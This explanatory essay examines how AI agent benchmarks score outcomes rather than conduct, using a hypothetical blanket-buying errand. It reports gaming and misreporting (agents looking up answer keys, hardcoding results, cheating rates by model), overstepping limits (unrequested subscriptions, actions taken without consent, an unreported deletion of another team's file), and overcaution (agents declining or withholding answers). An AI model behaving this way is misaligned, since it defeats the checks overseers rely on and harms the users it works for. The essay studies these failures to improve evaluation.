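The errand would need changes to fit some benchmarks. BFCL would need a simulated shop among its services. GAIA has no purchasing tasks, so its version would be the question "What is the product code of the cheapest red blanket?" OSWorld's checkers inspect the computer rather than the shop, so the task there would also include saving the receipt as a file. The verdicts below follow from the published rules and assume that the checker makes no mistakes.

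| Benchmark and what its rule covers | Clean purchase | Newsletter | Lucky guess | Question | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn: the shop's state and the results of lookups | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| τ-bench: the whole database at the end | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass, if the agent orders after the reply | Fail |
| GAIA: the product code in the final answer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
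| WebArena and VisualWebArena: the latest order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| OSWorld: the saved receipt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Online-Mind2Web: the actions and screenshots | Pass | Probably pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| WebArena-Pro: a rubric | Pass | Pass, unless a criterion forbids it | Fail, if a criterion requires comparing prices | Fail | Fail |

The newsletter run passes, or probably passes, in five of the seven rows. WebArena and VisualWebArena check the latest order, which is correct. Online-Mind2Web's judge takes its key points from the instruction, which doesn't mention newsletters. BFCL and τ-bench compare the shop's data with a reference copy, so they detect the subscription if the simulated shop records it.

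The false report passes under GAIA's rule because the agent did find the right product, and the scoring code compares only the product code.

BFCL and Online-Mind2Web both mark the lucky guess as a failure, but only because they require particular steps. The agent never received the sorted list that BFCL's reference lookup returned, and it never used the sort function that Online-Mind2Web's judge requires. An agent that read all the prices page by page instead of guessing could fail for the same reasons.

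An agent that asks the clarifying question succeeds only in τ-bench, where a simulated customer can reply and the agent can then place the order. A real customer who needs the blanket by Friday would probably prefer that the agent ask before buying.

### Side effects and broken rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues at IBM Research, 2024) measures how often agents finish a task but break a rule along the way. Its 375 office-style tasks use two sites from WebArena, GitLab and the shop administration site, as well as SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The tasks come with 3,057 rules in total, such as "ask before deleting a customer record", "don't make up a bank account number" and "keep new projects private even if the user wants them public".

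The agents saw the rules with every observation, so they couldn't have broken them out of ignorance. Checking programs then looked through each run for violations. The main measure is completion under policy (CuP). For T tasks, let Cₜ be 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and let Vₜ be the number of violations in that run. Then

CuP = (1/T) × the sum of Cₜ over all tasks where Vₜ = 0.

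A completed task earns no credit if the agent commits even one violation. An agent that breaks no rules because it does nothing also earns no credit, so the measure penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness.

| Agent, all running GPT-4o | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
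| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

About 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. In most violations, the agent either acted without the user's consent or made up or altered information.

WebVoyager broke no rules in about 80% of the tasks it completed, compared with under 60% for the other two agents. Levy and colleagues attribute this to limited ability rather than better compliance, because WebVoyager seldom got far enough for the rules to apply.

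The average CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack good ways of handling several constraints at once, but I think the drop could have another explanation.

If completion stays at 24.3%, a CuP of 18.2% means that agents follow a single rule in 75% of the tasks they complete. With five independent rules of the same difficulty, they would follow all five in 0.75⁵, or 24%, of completed tasks, which gives a CuP of about 5.8%. The observed 7.1% is slightly higher, so the drop could come just from having more rules to break.

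These results are from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may follow rules much better. The 24.3% also overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, because a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded.

CuP covers only written rules, so it would miss the newsletter subscription unless a rule prohibited subscriptions. τ-bench's database comparison catches the subscription either way but can't detect a missing request for permission, so a benchmark could use both checks.

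Users do complain about unrequested changes. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, placing 43% under "overeagerness" and 17% under destructive actions. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. These shares don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong.

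### Shortcuts to a pass

Behaviour like the lucky guess also occurs in real runs. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find described behaviours in large numbers of transcripts, and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. The main analysis covered 1,634 runs on three benchmarks: AssistantBench, which has questions about the live web; CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers; and SciCode, which tests scientific programming.

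On AssistantBench, some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the search. Others searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and found its answers. On the two programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests. A checker that compares only the final answer can't distinguish these shortcuts from honest work.

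The US standards agency NIST calls one such shortcut "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. Looking up the answer key fits this definition. Remembering a fact from training, as GPT-4 did on some GAIA questions, is harder to classify, because the model would still know the fact in ordinary use.

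The logs also contained errors more serious than a success rate shows. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. τ-bench's database comparison should fail such a booking, since the payment method is part of the reservation, but an agent that wrongly declines to book at all also scores zero. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about web benchmarks, where an agent that leaks a user's card details gets the same zero as one that gives no answer.

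In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on several of these benchmarks without solving the tasks, using an agent designed for that purpose.

The best recent figures for ordinary agents come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

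| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 also clearly cheats less than Opus 5, so cheating does not simply increase with ability.

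Gray Swan keeps its test items private. The rates can't be carried over to WebArena or OSWorld, which offer different opportunities to cheat. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

If a model cheats in half of its runs on one set of tasks, a high score on another set needs a closer look. A model with a pass rate of 80% may have done 80% of the tasks, or it may have done fewer and passed some of the others by cheating. The only way to tell is to examine the trajectories.

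### Declining and asking

The agent that stops to ask about delivery is in a difficult position, because the benchmarks treat caution so differently:

| Benchmark | When declining passes | What happens after a question |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | When no function fits and the model makes no call | The next scripted message arrives, whatever the question was |
| τ-bench | When the right outcome is an unchanged database | The simulated customer replies |
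| GAIA | Never | Nobody replies |
| WebArena | On unachievable tasks, with the answer "N/A" | Nobody replies |
| VisualWebArena | On unachievable tasks, with the right reason | Nobody replies |
| OSWorld | On infeasible tasks, with the response FAIL | Nobody replies, except in OSWorld 2.0 |

An agent gets credit for declining a task only if the designers decided in advance that declining was correct. Otherwise it fails, even if it declines because a site is down or because the instruction has two reasonable meanings.

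On every other task, declining and getting it wrong both score zero, so an agent has nothing to lose by trying. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0, and a wrong result costs c points. An agent that succeeds with probability p should expect p − c(1 − p) points from an attempt, so attempting the task is worthwhile only if

p > c / (1 + c).

These benchmarks don't penalize wrong actions (c = 0), so an agent should act if it has any chance of being right. If buying the wrong blanket is as bad as buying the right one is good, c is 1 and the agent should be more than 50% sure before buying. If an action does four times as much harm when wrong as good when right, as deleting a customer's records might, the agent should be more than 80% sure.

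AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, sometimes found the information it needed but lost points by not answering, because it was uncertain whether the information was sufficient. This may have been too much caution, but an accuracy score alone can't distinguish excessive caution from sensible caution.

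ST-WebAgentBench uses some of the same sites as WebArena but takes the opposite approach. The agent must message the user for permission before an irreversible action, and skipping this message is a violation. A simulated user approves every request so the agent can carry on.

That arrangement tests whether the agent asks, but not whether it respects a refusal. The checker also compares the wording of the request with a template, so an agent that asks clearly in unexpected words might fail. In τ-bench, the simulated customers can say no, but an agent that never asks can still pass.

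### The same task, five times

An average over hundreds of tasks doesn't show how likely an agent is to succeed at a particular one, such as ordering a customer's blanket. τ-bench's pass^k partly addresses this by requiring the agent to succeed in every attempt at the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went further. They ran each GAIA and τ-bench task five times, and also tested how agents coped with faults and changes to the prompt, and whether the agents' stated confidence matched their results.

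Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency across runs, predictability (whether confidence matches success) and robustness to disturbances. Safety has a separate score because it measures a different kind of thing, according to Princeton University's *Methodology* page.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives results for 15 agents. These four show how little accuracy alone reveals:

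| Accuracy | Consistency of outcomes | Calibration | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent is as consistent as the most accurate one because it fails the same questions every time, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. The agents with 68.5% and 62.8% accuracy make a better comparison. Their accuracy is similar, but the second is much more likely to get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

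Calibration measures whether an agent that says it is 90% sure is right about 90% of the time. The agent that scored 68.5% is much better calibrated than the one that scored 79.2%. For some purposes it would be the better choice, because a user could pass the answers it is unsure about to a person and trust the rest. GAIA's scoring does not take calibration into account.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* concludes that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. The GAIA scores fit that description, partly because of how the measures work. An agent that almost always fails can score 0.84 for consistency, which leaves a better agent little room to improve on that score.

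### When a page fails to load

Real websites don't always respond as promptly as benchmark websites usually do. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested how this affects agents by placing a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the benchmark sites. The proxy could delay a page, replace it with an error message or add a pop-up, without any change to the agent or the benchmark.

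They used this on WebArena (660 tasks, without the map), WebVoyager and REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber. Each benchmark had its own agent, running GPT-4o. In a second test, they added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network errors | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
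| Network errors, with the instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server errors | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server errors, with the instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent averaged 12.6 steps without faults and about three with faults. It often stopped as soon as it reached an error page, where a person would have tried again.

An agent that reports a task as impossible after a network error is wrong, but WebArena marks that answer correct on unachievable tasks, of which the full benchmark has 36. The agent passed only about 24 tasks under network errors. It may have passed some of them by giving up, in which case the real drop was even larger.

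The added instruction almost completely restored the WebVoyager score, so that agent could do the tasks but didn't think to refresh. It helped much less on WebArena and not at all with network errors on REAL, where the difference is a single task. (For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text gives a far smaller gain than its table, so that figure is doubtful.)

Agents did worse on the pop-up test, in which a message offered free bitcoin for clicking "ACCEPT", a button that led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks, and the two other models did so in 97 and 110. Some agents then continued their task on the wrong site, including one that searched there for a laptop.

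Agents don't always handle faults this badly. Rabanser and colleagues made tools and services fail with a probability of 20%, and 14 of the 15 agents on Princeton's GAIA page score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. Changes to the prompt affected the agents more, with robustness scores from 0.66 to 1.00. The two experiments differ in their models, tools and types of fault, so we can't attribute the contrast to newer models alone. But it suggests that recovering from a failed tool call is easier than recovering from a web page that won't load, at least for the agents tested.

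### The case for checking only outcomes

Despite these omissions, most benchmarks still check only the result, mainly because many routes to the same result are valid. Designers moved away from recorded demonstrations for the same reason.

Checking a result with code also takes little effort and is repeatable, whereas grading conduct usually requires a person or a language model to read the whole trajectory, and either can miss things. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in agents' runs, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

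Outcome scores also reward some good conduct indirectly. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work, for example by comparing search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Those that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Checking may not have caused all of this difference, since agents have more chances to check their work when a task is going well. But an agent that never checks its work will probably score lower.

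The argument is weakest where bad conduct doesn't lower the score. WebArena doesn't penalize an agent for subscribing a customer to a newsletter, and τ-bench doesn't penalize it for skipping a request for permission. In GAIA, guessing helps the score. If developers select or train agents on such scores, the scores won't discourage these habits, and some will become more common.

A benchmark can grade an agent's conduct without prescribing its route. A rule against signing the customer up for anything leaves open every way of finding the blanket, whereas requiring the agent to sort by price would exclude other ways. Most rules an employer would care about are prohibitions like this or apply to one critical moment, such as asking before a deletion. Programs can check many of them against the database or the list of actions, which keeps the grading repeatable.

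Shortcuts are harder to prohibit because designers can't list them all. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deals with this by planting shortcuts in a set of command-line and programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one without a person or an LLM judge having to interpret the trajectory. The benchmark detects only the planted shortcuts, so an agent that avoids those might still take one that the designers didn't know about.
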